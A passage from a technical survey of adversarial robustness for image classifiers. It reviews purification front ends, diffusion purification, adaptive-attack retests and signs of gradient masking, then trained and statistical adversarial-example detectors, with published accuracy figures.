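| K-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 13.1% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 35% | 15% | Tramèr and colleagues |
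| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Total variation minimisation discards a random half of the pixels and looks for an image that matches the other half while varying as little as possible between neighbouring pixels. Quilting rebuilds the picture from a library of a million clean 5 × 5 pixel patches, choosing one that resembles the input at each position. Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of both methods to their randomness and lack of derivatives. As they also argued, a quilted image consists only of pixels that the attacker never touched, but the attacker's changes still influence which patches the front end chooses.

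The "grey-box" attacker in the original evaluation knew the classifier's weights but not that there was a defence, so the figure of over 60% isn't directly comparable with the retest. Against JPEG, the retest used BPDA, treating the defence as the identity function when computing gradients. It added EOT for the other two defences. Every targeted attack on the strongest defence succeeded. Quilting may hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it selects patches.

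Researchers still test JPEG compression as a low-compute defence, with similar results. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applied it to the images that an AI agent receives when it browses web shops. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker unaware of the compression and 8.3% against one who adapted to it. When the defence was random noise instead of compression, accuracy was 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the margins of error are wide, but both drops are much larger than those margins.

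**Defense-GAN** uses a generator G, trained on clean digits, that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. For each input x, the front end searches by gradient descent for the z whose image is closest to x, and passes G(z) to the classifier. The designers tested this with a C&W attack that computed gradients through the entire search. Even with no limit on how much it could change the images, the attack succeeded on under 5% of them against the strongest version and on 30% against the weakest.

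Athalye and colleagues avoided the search by attacking the generator's own images. They looked for a z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. This always worked, and the average change had an ℓ2 length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended network. The generator can therefore produce adversarial digits, and a perfect projection would pass them on unchanged.

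The real search is imperfect and moves these images slightly, which often stops them from fooling the classifier. A second attack, using BPDA, left accuracy at 55%, with changes up to nearly three times as large as the average needed to fool the undefended network. The system partly resisted this attack because its search was inaccurate, which is the opposite of the reason its designers gave. A more accurate search would probably weaken the defence.

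**The sparse Fourier transform.** This defence has a theorem behind it. The attacker may change any t pixels by any amount, so the front end receives y = x + e with t non-zero entries in e. It starts with zero as its estimate of both the image and e, then repeats two steps:

1. subtract the current estimate of e from y and keep the K largest cosine coefficients of the result as the new estimate of the image,
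2. subtract the previous image estimate from y and keep the t largest remaining pixel values as the new estimate of e.

This can separate the two because a cosine wave spreads over the whole image, so a few waves cannot easily reproduce a change to a few pixels. Let R be the length of the part of the clean image outside its K largest coefficients. Bafna and colleagues prove that, if t is small enough compared with N/K, the error in each of those K recovered coefficients is at most a constant times R√(t/N), however much the attacker changed each pixel. An ordinary top-K projection lacks this protection because one extremely bright pixel would dominate all the coefficients.

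The theorem limits the distance between the repaired image and the clean one after compression. It doesn't guarantee that the classifier gives both the same label. Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples may remain within that distance, but they thought it unclear how an attacker would reach them, because they believed the defence was non-differentiable.

The theorem's conditions are also too strict for these images. Its proof requires any pattern made of 3K waves to be almost perpendicular to any change on 3t pixels, with an overlap of at most 0.19. For MNIST, K was 40 and N is 784, so some pattern of 120 waves has an overlap of at least √(120/784) = 0.39 with a single pixel. The condition therefore fails even for t = 1.

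The original experiments used adversarial examples made against the classifier alone, which the front end then repaired. In one test, the defender knew how many pixels the attacker had changed. Tramèr and colleagues found that every step of the pipeline was in fact differentiable and ran an existing ℓ0 attack through all of it. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, almost the same as the 15 reported for an undefended network. They had doubted the original result because changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read some digits differently.

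**K-winners-take-all** applies top-K selection inside the classifier. In the version retested, each layer keeps the largest 10% of its activations and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which activations one layer keeps, which in turn changes which ones the next layer keeps, and the output jumps. The designers introduced these jumps to make gradients useless.

Tramèr and colleagues plotted the difference between the correct class's raw score and the next highest score along a random line from a clean image. Even over changes of up to 0.1%, the plot consisted of flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. A gradient describes only the attacker's current flat stretch, so PGD made no steady progress and seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

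The designers wrongly assumed that a defence that defeats gradients defeats every attack. Their strongest attack that didn't use the defended model's gradients was transfer from a separately trained copy, which can differ greatly from the original internally. The successful attack estimated the average slope over a wide neighbourhood, using 20,000 random perturbations per step with a spread of 8/255. Over that distance the jumps largely cancel, leaving the underlying trend, as they did between 0.45 and 0.65 in the rounding example. With 100 steps, the attack needs about two million evaluations per image.

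**ME-Net** deletes random pixels and estimates the full image from those that remain. This is possible because neighbouring rows and columns of a photograph resemble each other, so a few patterns can describe most of it. ME-Net's designers tested it with BPDA, but used only one random mask per step. Averaging the gradient over 40 masks lowers accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%.

Tramèr and colleagues also removed the front end and attacked the classifier alone, but could not get its accuracy below 10%. That is unusually high for a network that never trained on adversarial examples. Training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made the classifier somewhat more robust, so much of the remaining 15% accuracy probably comes from the classifier rather than the front end.

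Combining such front ends with adversarial training can leave a classifier less robust than adversarial training alone. ME-Net's architecture reaches over 40% accuracy under attack with adversarial training alone, but only 32% when the two defences are combined. K-winners-take-all fell almost to zero, and thermometer encoding with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone. In each case, the masked gradients probably also weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak adversarial examples.

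### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is a more capable successor to PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds enough noise to an input to hide the attacker's change but not the main content, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. The result should be a natural image that shows the same object, and the classifier needs no retraining.

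This design makes gradients random and memory-intensive. Ordinary software stores every intermediate result to compute a gradient, which quickly exhausts a graphics processor's memory. DiffPure's designers therefore approximated the gradients, and measured 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing tests insufficient and switched to exact gradients with more averaging.

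Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, did the same on a larger scale. Their attack saves only the intermediate images and recomputes each step during the backward pass. This takes about twice as long, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. They also tested energy-based purification, an alternative that moves the image towards more probable ones in 1,500 small steps. The published figures in the table come from earlier tests with approximate gradients.

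| Defence | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Published | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70.64% | 42.75% |
| DiffPure, ResNet-50 classifier | ImageNet, 4/255 | 40.93% | 22% |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 classifier | ImageNet, 4/255 | 44.39% | 34% |
| Energy-based purification | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.90% | 6.08% |

The tests used 510 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Du and colleagues trained a new version of the energy-based defence with smoother units. It scored 49.8% under BPDA, close to the published figure, so the change of units explains little of the drop.

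BPDA works badly against DiffPure when it uses the identity to approximate the purifier. It left accuracy at 86.08%, about twice the figure under exact gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to how much each front end alters clean images. JPEG and simple blurring return almost the same picture, so the identity is a fair approximation. Diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to clean images, so the identity approximates them poorly. A defence may therefore survive BPDA only because the approximation is poor.

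*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found that earlier attempts at exact gradients also contained errors. For example, some rounded the time steps differently on the forward and backward passes, and others averaged over too few samples. The largest correction was to the attack on MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Gradients through the guidance need second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default, so the original attack had almost no gradient to follow. MimicDiffusion's reported accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.78%, even when the defender took a majority vote over many purifications.

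A random defence may classify the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time, so its score depends on how repeated runs are counted. In the main CIFAR-10 test by Kassis and colleagues, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 17.19% when a single error in ten purifications counted as a success for the attacker, and 39.45% when the majority decided. The stricter rule suits a spam filter, where the sender can try again, but it overstates how often any one answer is wrong. An image with a 10% chance of error each time has a 65% chance of at least one error in ten. Du and colleagues average over 50 purifications, which is closer to a majority vote, and their result of 42.75% is close to the majority result above. Both are slightly below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for adversarial training in 2017, though the attacks and test images differ. DiffPure is more accurate on clean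 images, at over 90% in both tests.

The remaining robustness seems to come largely from the noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence would use, and concluded that the purifiers have little ability to remove adversarial changes. Kassis and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker's gradients pass through the diffusion model, so the attack can steer that model into producing adversarial images. Their theorem makes this precise but doesn't establish how often the steering succeeds, so the evidence is still mainly experimental.

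The same study gets around the noise with smooth changes that shift groups of neighbouring pixels together, since noise masks broad changes less easily than changes to single pixels. The attack limits a learned measure of visual difference instead of a norm. Under majority voting, it left DiffPure with at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. This doesn't refute the ℓ∞ figures, because the attack may exceed the ℓ∞ budget, but a defence meant to return any input to the natural images should handle it. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on two standard diffusion purifiers and measured 0.0% accuracy for both, while its own purifier did better.

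New purifiers continue to appear with higher figures. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes all randomness and reports 69.08% under BPDA, against 39.16% for the previous best method. BPDA overstated the robustness of the energy-based defence by more than 40 points, so this figure needs an exact-gradient test before anyone relies on it.

### Signs of masking

Some test results are impossible, or nearly so, if the attack is working properly. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists several:

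- **One-step attacks beat many-step attacks.** An attack with more steps should do at least as well, so if FGSM finds more adversarial examples than PGD, PGD is probably getting stuck.
- **Transfer or gradient-free attacks beat gradient attacks.** The 2020 dictionary front end showed this sign. So did the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding: examples transferred from another network cut its accuracy to 67%, when the designers' own full-access attack had left it at 80%.
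- **Accuracy stays above zero at very large budgets.** With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class. Defense-GAN's survival under an unlimited C&W attack was therefore a warning about the attack.
- **A larger budget doesn't help, or random guessing finds what gradients miss.** Both suggest that the gradients point nowhere useful.

Designers sometimes misread signs of gradient masking. One defence, which combined several networks through error-correcting codes, still had nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. Its designers noted that accuracy fell as the budget grew and took this as evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues traced the result to numerically unstable logarithms after each network. An attack that bypassed the logarithms and used several restarts cut accuracy at a budget of about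 8/255 from 57% to under 5%.

Masking can also occur without any of these signs, so their absence doesn't show that a defence is free of it. Athalye and colleagues reduced the claimed accuracy of all but two of the nine ICLR defences. One of those two was an adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had developed and checked for all of these signs.

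## Training a subnetwork to flag adversarial inputs

A detector has an easier task than a front end in one respect, because it only has to identify altered inputs, without undoing the attacker's change or recovering the right label. In early 2017, three groups tried the most direct approach, generating adversarial examples and training a network to recognise them.

### Attaching a detector to a classifier

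Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to a 32-layer residual network, a standard design in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. They first trained the network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, and it classified 91.3% of the test set correctly. They then froze its weights and added one adversarial copy of each training image, which gave the detector 90,000 images to train on, half labelled 0 (legitimate) and half labelled 1 (adversarial).

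The detector is a small convolutional network. If p(x) is its estimate of the probability that an image x is adversarial, and x′ is the altered copy of x, training lowers the cross-entropy

−log(1 − p(x)) − log p(x′),

which approaches zero as p approaches 0 for the original and 1 for the copy. Training took 20 epochs, or passes through the data. In the tests, the detector received each image on its own, without the original for comparison.

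The adversarial copies came from FGSM, DeepFool, and ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions of a ten-step attack much like PGD but without the random start. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and stops as soon as the label changes. The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 1 to 4 levels out of 255, at most half the usual budget on this dataset. The ℓ2 budgets ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

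The test set had equal numbers of clean and altered images, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The detectors were more than 80% accurate for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate for attacks that pushed it below 10%. Among attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy equally, FGSM was the easiest to detect and DeepFool the hardest. These figures include altered images that the classifier still labelled correctly. Missing one of those does no harm, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much protection a detector gives.

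Metzen and colleagues also tried attaching the detector at several points. A middle layer worked best for FGSM and the ten-step attacks. Its features are already fairly abstract, but it still has the image's full 32 × 32 resolution. The deepest attachment point worked best for DeepFool.

They repeated the experiment with larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, using VGG-16 as the classifier. Detection accuracy was at least 85% except for the ten-step ℓ2 attack at its smallest budget, which allows an average change of about one level per colour value. There, the detector did no better than guessing. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget recognised these small changes with 78% accuracy. The small changes were therefore detectable, but the detector trained directly on them had not learned the pattern.

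A network can, perhaps surprisingly, detect changes that people can't see. To explain this, Metzen and colleagues start from the boundary-tilting account of adversarial examples, in which an attack moves an image off the data towards a nearby class boundary. A detector then only has to recognise moves in those directions. This works if an attack moves similar images in similar directions, but fails if it picks irregularly among the many changes that would fool the classifier. On this view, the detector recognises the directions that one attack algorithm tends to use, and another algorithm may use different ones.

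### Two simpler designs

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) built the detector into the classifier by adding a class for all adversarial examples. They trained an ordinary network, made adversarial examples against it, and then trained a new network with the extra class on both clean and adversarial inputs. Each training batch was two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial.

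Unlike a separate detector, this design changes how the system classifies clean inputs. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, depending on the attack used in training, and the network put about 0.5% of clean digits in the extra class. It flagged over 99.7% of FGSM examples with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.2 or more, and 83.8% of examples from JSMA, an attack that changes one pixel at a time, choosing the one whose change most favours the wrong class.

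An advantage of the extra class is that the network may still correctly label an adversarial example it fails to flag. Grosse and colleagues used an ordinary network to make weak FGSM examples, with a budget of 0.1, and tested them on a network trained to detect examples with a budget of 0.275. It flagged only 55.7% of them but correctly labelled another 42.7%, leaving 1.6% misclassified.

The design did less well on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by yes-or-no features. The defended network flagged 98.6% of the JSMA examples that the attacker made on an ordinary network. When the attacker knew the design and made the examples on their own network with an extra class, the defended network flagged only 47.1% and misclassified 35.8%, even though the attacker didn't have its parameters.

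Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, used a separate network that classifies images as clean or adversarial from their raw pixels and needs no access to the original classifier when it runs. Its accuracy against FGSM was about 99% or higher on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It tended to flag either nearly all the adversarial examples in a test or almost none.

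### What carries over to other budgets and attacks

Gong and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 detector on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.03 and then varied the budget.

| Budget in the test | Adversarial examples flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.03 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% |

A simple model reproduces this pattern. Suppose the detector relies on a single quantity that is zero for clean images and grows in proportion to the attack's budget. Training it to separate clean images from attacks with a budget of 0.03 would put the threshold near 0.015. The detector would then flag an attack at 0.1 but miss one at 0.01. Real detectors use many quantities, but Metzen and colleagues found that theirs also carried over fairly well from small budgets to large ones and poorly from large to small.

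A defender can't ignore these small changes, because they often fool an undefended network. In one of Metzen and colleagues' tests, changes of a single level per colour value brought the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

A detector's performance against an attack it was not trained on is less predictable. The table gives the accuracy of Metzen and colleagues' detectors on the ten ImageNet classes, with one column for each training attack.

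| Tested on | FGSM | Ten-step ℓ∞ | Ten-step ℓ2 | DeepFool ℓ2 | DeepFool ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 88% | 63% | 84% | 89% |
| Ten-step ℓ∞ | 84% | 87% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Ten-step ℓ2 | 66% | 74% | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| DeepFool ℓ2 | 61% | 66% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| DeepFool ℓ∞ | 80% | 83% | 69% | 83% | 91% |

The test set had only 500 images and their adversarial copies, so gaps of two or three points mean little, but some gaps were much larger. A detector trained on FGSM did little better than guessing against the ℓ2 version of DeepFool, while those trained on DeepFool reached at least 81% against every attack tested. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors generalise best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

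That rule doesn't specify which attack to train on. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on the ten-step attacks generalised well to other attacks, but those trained on DeepFool did not. Results for the simpler designs conflict. A network that Grosse and colleagues trained on JSMA flagged 96.6% of FGSM digits at a budget of 0.275, while one trained on FGSM flagged only 9.6% of JSMA digits. Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on either attack did not generalise to the other. The difference may come from the training examples, since Grosse and colleagues let JSMA change up to 200 of a digit's 784 pixels. When Gong and colleagues trained a detector on a mixture of both attacks, it was over 99% accurate on each.

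### A stronger attack that ignores the detector

All of these tests used fairly simple attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the three designs and tested them with their own attack. They began with the zero-knowledge case, in which the attacker targets only the undefended classifier. The detectors had the advantage of training on examples from the same attack.

Both of the simpler designs detected nearly all the adversarial examples on MNIST. The network with an extra class flagged 98.5% of them and correctly labelled about half of the rest, and the separate detector caught 98%. The nearly constant border pixels that made attacks detectable with PCA may have helped these designs too.

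On CIFAR-10, the same two designs reached a true positive rate of 70% only with a false positive rate of 40%. Carlini and Wagner write that neither design claimed to protect CIFAR-10, but Gong and colleagues had reported about 99% accuracy on it against FGSM. The detector of Metzen and colleagues was hard to train, and its results were very sensitive to the settings. The best version Carlini and Wagner could produce caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples, but only 81% of C&W examples at a false positive rate of 28%.

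A false positive rate of 28% is unusable in most settings. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, this detector catches about 8 of them and also flags about 2,800 legitimate ones, so only about one alarm in 350 is real. The attacker in this test did not take the detector into account. When the attacker did, all three designs failed almost completely.

The C&W changes had an average ℓ2 length of 0.169 on the undefended network, well within the range of budgets that Metzen and colleagues had used. Their shape probably matters more than their size. FGSM moves nearly every colour value up or down by the same amount, which leaves a uniform texture that a convolutional network can easily learn. C&W adjusts each value separately and only as far as is useful. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) reports a milder version of the same effect. Its detector needs no training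 and measures how sharply an image varies from pixel to pixel. PGD raised this measure less than FGSM did, even though it fooled the classifier more often.

### Choices in building a detector

A detector that takes raw pixels as input works with any classifier, even one whose internals the defender can't access. A detector that takes a hidden layer's output can be smaller, because the classifier has already computed useful features. The hidden-layer detector also did better in Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 tests, catching more adversarial examples with fewer false alarms against the same attack. A middle layer is a reasonable default, but the DeepFool results suggest trying several.

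The evidence favours training on a mixture of attacks that includes strong ones and more than one norm. Later detectors generalise better than those of 2017, but their accuracy still tends to drop on attacks outside the training set. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains small classifiers on 51 statistics of each image, such as the strength of its fine detail and the directions of its edges. Their accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% on attacks included in training and 86.17% to 99.6% on others. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the 2017 design of a frozen main network and a small trained detector. The main network scores how well an image matches a fixed set of text descriptions, and the detector looks for unusual patterns in the scores. This detector also works best on the attacks it was trained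 on, although it remains useful against others.

An attack that is missing from a detector's training set can still closely resemble one that is included. In *Discerning the Chaos* (Jain, Roy and colleagues, 2024), a detector trained on FGSM and PGD recognised over 99.9% of examples from three attacks outside its training set, but all three were variants of FGSM or PGD. A second version, trained on FGSM and DeepFool, recognised 95.1% of PGD examples and 84.2% of C&W examples, and wrongly flagged about 8% of clean images.

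A detector trained only on clean and adversarial images may learn to flag any noise, so Jain and colleagues added images with ordinary camera-like noise as a separate category. Such noise hardly affected their classifier, which predicted gender from photographs of faces. It was still 97.8% accurate on images with Gaussian noise, so rejecting them would have discarded mostly correct answers. The detector also correctly categorised 94.3% of images with speckle noise, which was not in its training set.

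Training on small perturbation budgets also protects against larger ones, but the ImageNet failure shows that such training can be hard to get started. One could train on a large budget first and then lower it gradually, since the detector for the larger budget had already learned much of the pattern. Another option is to mix budgets, which Gong and colleagues note had already been used in adversarial training to deal with the same problem.

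Metzen and colleagues trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues used twice as many clean images as adversarial ones, which makes sense for a network that also has to keep classifying digits. The training ratio will rarely match the ratio in use. Suppose a well-calibrated detector trained on equal numbers gives an image a 0.9 probability of being adversarial, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one input in 1,000 is adversarial in use, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

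It is therefore better to set the threshold by the false positive rate the system can tolerate, and then measure how many attacks the detector catches. *Learning to Verify* (2026) does this, allowing false positives on at most 5% of clean images. At that limit, protection was still uneven across norms. The detector performed similarly under three ℓ∞ attacks designed to evade it, but its results under an ℓ2 C&W attack varied between datasets.

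The threshold also depends on which clean data the defender uses to set it. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a detector trained on simulated physics events and then tested on real ones. The detector accepted most of the real events but flagged some as adversarial, although nobody had tampered with them. A detector may need a new threshold whenever the legitimate data change, even if the attacks stay the same.

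### Moving a detector to another network

Replacing the classifier is also a problem for a detector attached to a hidden layer, because the detector was trained on the old network's features. A new network arranges its features differently, even if it does the same task.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests several detectors, all trained on FGSM and PGD examples made for a ResNet-18, on C&W examples made for that network and for a different one. One older method, which measures how far an image's hidden features lie from those typical of its class, caught 51% of the examples made for the ResNet-18 but only 17% of those made for the other network. Feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's output before and after simplifying the image, caught 91% of the latter. But its overall accuracy was 73.5%, which implies that it also flagged about 44% of clean images. The paper's own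 detector was much more accurate, at 97.5% on the ResNet-18 and 95% on the other network.

In *GraphRectify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far try to adapt an existing detector instead of training a new one. Their detector reads four layers of the classifier and condenses each into a list of 128 numbers. A second part computes how similar the four lists are to one another, combines them accordingly, and outputs the probability of an attack. When the classifier changes, this second part stays frozen. The defender trains only new components that condense the new network's layers, plus a small correction for each layer:

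corrected list = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old)).

Here v_new and v_old are the lists of numbers that the new and old networks produce for the same image, and R is a small trained network. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can change each number by at most 0.1.

The tests covered CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (photographs in ten classes, with fewer labelled examples), and three changes of network, including one from ResNet-18 to the quite different MobileNetV2. Each of the four attacks targeted both the classifier and the detector. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over all attacks, datasets and changes of network. The last two columns also average over different amounts of training data.

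| | Old detector, not adapted | New detector from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes of network | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.850 |

An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attribute the low values in the first column to the mismatch between the networks' features. The test itself probably also contributes, because the attacks lower the detector's score for adversarial images while the scores for clean images stay the same. Even a detector with random parameters would therefore tend to have an AUROC below 0.5. The result still shows that the old detector is useless without adaptation, but not that it has learned the opposite of what it should.

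GraphRectify's gain over training from scratch depends on how much data the defender has for the new network. With 1% of the training data, training from scratch was better on average (0.789 against 0.764 for GraphRectify), and on STL-10 it stayed ahead until at least a quarter of the data was available. GraphRectify did best on SVHN, at 0.938 against 0.819 for training from scratch.

The detectors trained from scratch may also have had too little training. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, they trained for five epochs of at most 20 batches each, or at most 12,800 clean images counting repeats. On CIFAR-10, their AUROC was 0.910 with 5% of the data and 0.888 with all of it, which suggests that they were not limited by a lack of data. GraphRectify had the same training limits but started from an already trained detector, so longer training from scratch might narrow the gap.

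With a fixed threshold of p = 0.5, GraphRectify's accuracy was only 70.8%, compared with 66.5% for the detectors trained from scratch. GraphRectify also needs the old network's features for every image, so a defender who switches to MobileNetV2 to save computation still has to run the old ResNet-18 as well.

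## Choosing what the detector measures

The detectors of early 2017 learned from examples what to look for in an image or a hidden layer, and they often learned the traces of one attack. Designers can instead choose a few quantities that should separate clean inputs from adversarial ones whatever the attack. They compute these quantities as the input passes through the network and train a small classifier on them. Because there are so few quantities, the classifier can be a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of them into a probability using learned weights. Sometimes a single threshold is enough, and designers can set it from clean data alone.

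Most of these quantities rest on the assumption that clean inputs lie close to a thin, curved surface in the network's feature space and that an attack pushes an input off that surface.

### Distance from the training data

Let h(x) be the output of the network's last hidden layer for an input x. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimate how densely the training images fill the space around h(x). If the network gives x the label t, and Xₜ is the set of training images of that class, the density score is

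KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ over s in Xₜ of exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² ).

A training image contributes nearly 1 to the sum if its features are close to those of x and nearly 0 if they are far away, and σ sets what counts as close. The detector flags x if the score is below a threshold. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog to get the label "cat", the altered image should have features unlike those of real cats, and so a low score.

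The same group also proposed a measure of uncertainty. They ran the network several times on the same input, switched off a different random set of units each time (a technique called dropout), and measured how much the output probabilities varied. They hoped that a clean image would get the same label every time and an adversarial one would not.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, look at how the distances to nearby points grow. If points fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the number of them within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates d from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours:

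LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k) ].

Four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an LID of about 1.7, while four at 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1 give about 23. A clean point on the surface usually has some neighbours much closer than others. A point that lies off the surface has no close neighbours, and its nearest ones are all about equally far away, which is typical of spaces with many dimensions. The detector computes LID at each layer, choosing neighbours from a random batch of clean images, and combines the values with a logistic regression.

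Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarise the training data more compactly. They compute the average features μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

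Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks differences in directions where clean features vary a lot and magnifies them where clean features vary little. Hendrycks and Gimpel did the same with pixels when they divided each PCA coefficient by its standard deviation.

Suppose there are two features, the average cat is at (0, 0), the average dog is at (10, 4), and Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The inverse of Σ has the rows (5, −4)/9 and (−4, 5)/9, so a point that differs from a class average by (a, b) is at a squared distance of (5a² − 8ab + 5b²)/9 from it.

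| Features of the input | Ordinary squared distance to cat | Mahalanobis, to cat | Mahalanobis, to dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 18 | (45 − 72 + 45)/9 = 2 | 21.6 |
| (2, −2) | 8 | (20 + 32 + 20)/9 = 8 | 12.9 |

The input at (2, −2) is closer to the average cat in ordinary distance, but its score is four times as high because it breaks the usual pattern of the two features rising and falling together. If the features of cats follow a normal distribution, the fraction of cats with a score above M is exp(−M/2), which is 37% for M = 2 and 1.8% for M = 8. A threshold of 7.8 would therefore flag about 2% of real cats, along with the input at (2, −2).

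### A cascade of linear classifiers

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, apply PCA to the output of each convolutional layer and train a linear SVM on the result. The SVMs form a cascade, which accepts an input only if every SVM does. This works well if each stage almost never rejects a clean input, because later stages can then catch adversarial inputs that earlier ones missed while adding few false positives. On ImageNet, the first stage caught 80% of the adversarial images generated with the attack from Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper, with no false positives.

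### MagNet: a detector and a front end in one

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) trains autoencoders only on clean images and uses them for two checks. The first measures the reconstruction error ‖x − A(x)‖, where A(x) is the rebuilt version of the input x. This error should be small for images like those in the training data and large for others, so the detector flags an input whose error exceeds a threshold set on clean images. The second check compares the classifier's outputs for x and A(x).

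If an input x passes these checks, the classifier receives the autoencoder's output A(x) instead of x. The autoencoder therefore also acts as a front end, moving the input back towards the clean data. This is meant to undo changes too small for the detector to catch.

Meng and Chen reported that MagNet worked against the strongest attacks of the time, including C&W, as long as the attacker didn't know about it. They conceded that an attacker with perfect knowledge was much harder to defend against. Against an attacker with limited knowledge, they proposed training several different autoencoders and picking one at random.

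Carlini and Wagner tested this case in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" Are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2017). They trained their own autoencoders, made examples that fooled all of them at once, and tried these examples on the defender's autoencoders. The attack nearly always succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. Keeping the choice of autoencoder secret helps little if one image can fool most of the candidates.

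### Where the signals mislead

Several of these measures fail even against an attacker who ignores the detector. In their 2017 survey of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner found that the density score detected C&W examples on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. The detector treats high density as a sign of a clean image, but for 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the adversarial version had a higher density than the original.

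A likely reason is that the score compares an input with the class the network assigns to it. The final layer computes its class scores directly from h(x), so an attack that raises the score for "cat" has to move the features in a direction typical of cats. But many real photographs are unusual examples of their class. Carlini and Wagner think the detector does well on MNIST because it is essentially a nearest-neighbour classifier, a type already known to resist attacks on digits.

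The cascade did worse. Carlini and Wagner trained it on C&W examples, and its first stage caught 62% of them on MNIST while wrongly rejecting 37% of clean digits. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 56% and 40%, not much better than guessing. Any stage can reject an input, so false positives accumulate. If each stage independently rejected 37% of clean inputs, six stages would reject 94%. The full cascades had false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

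Dropout uncertainty was the exception, catching 75% of C&W examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. But like the density score on MNIST, it failed against attacks designed to evade it.

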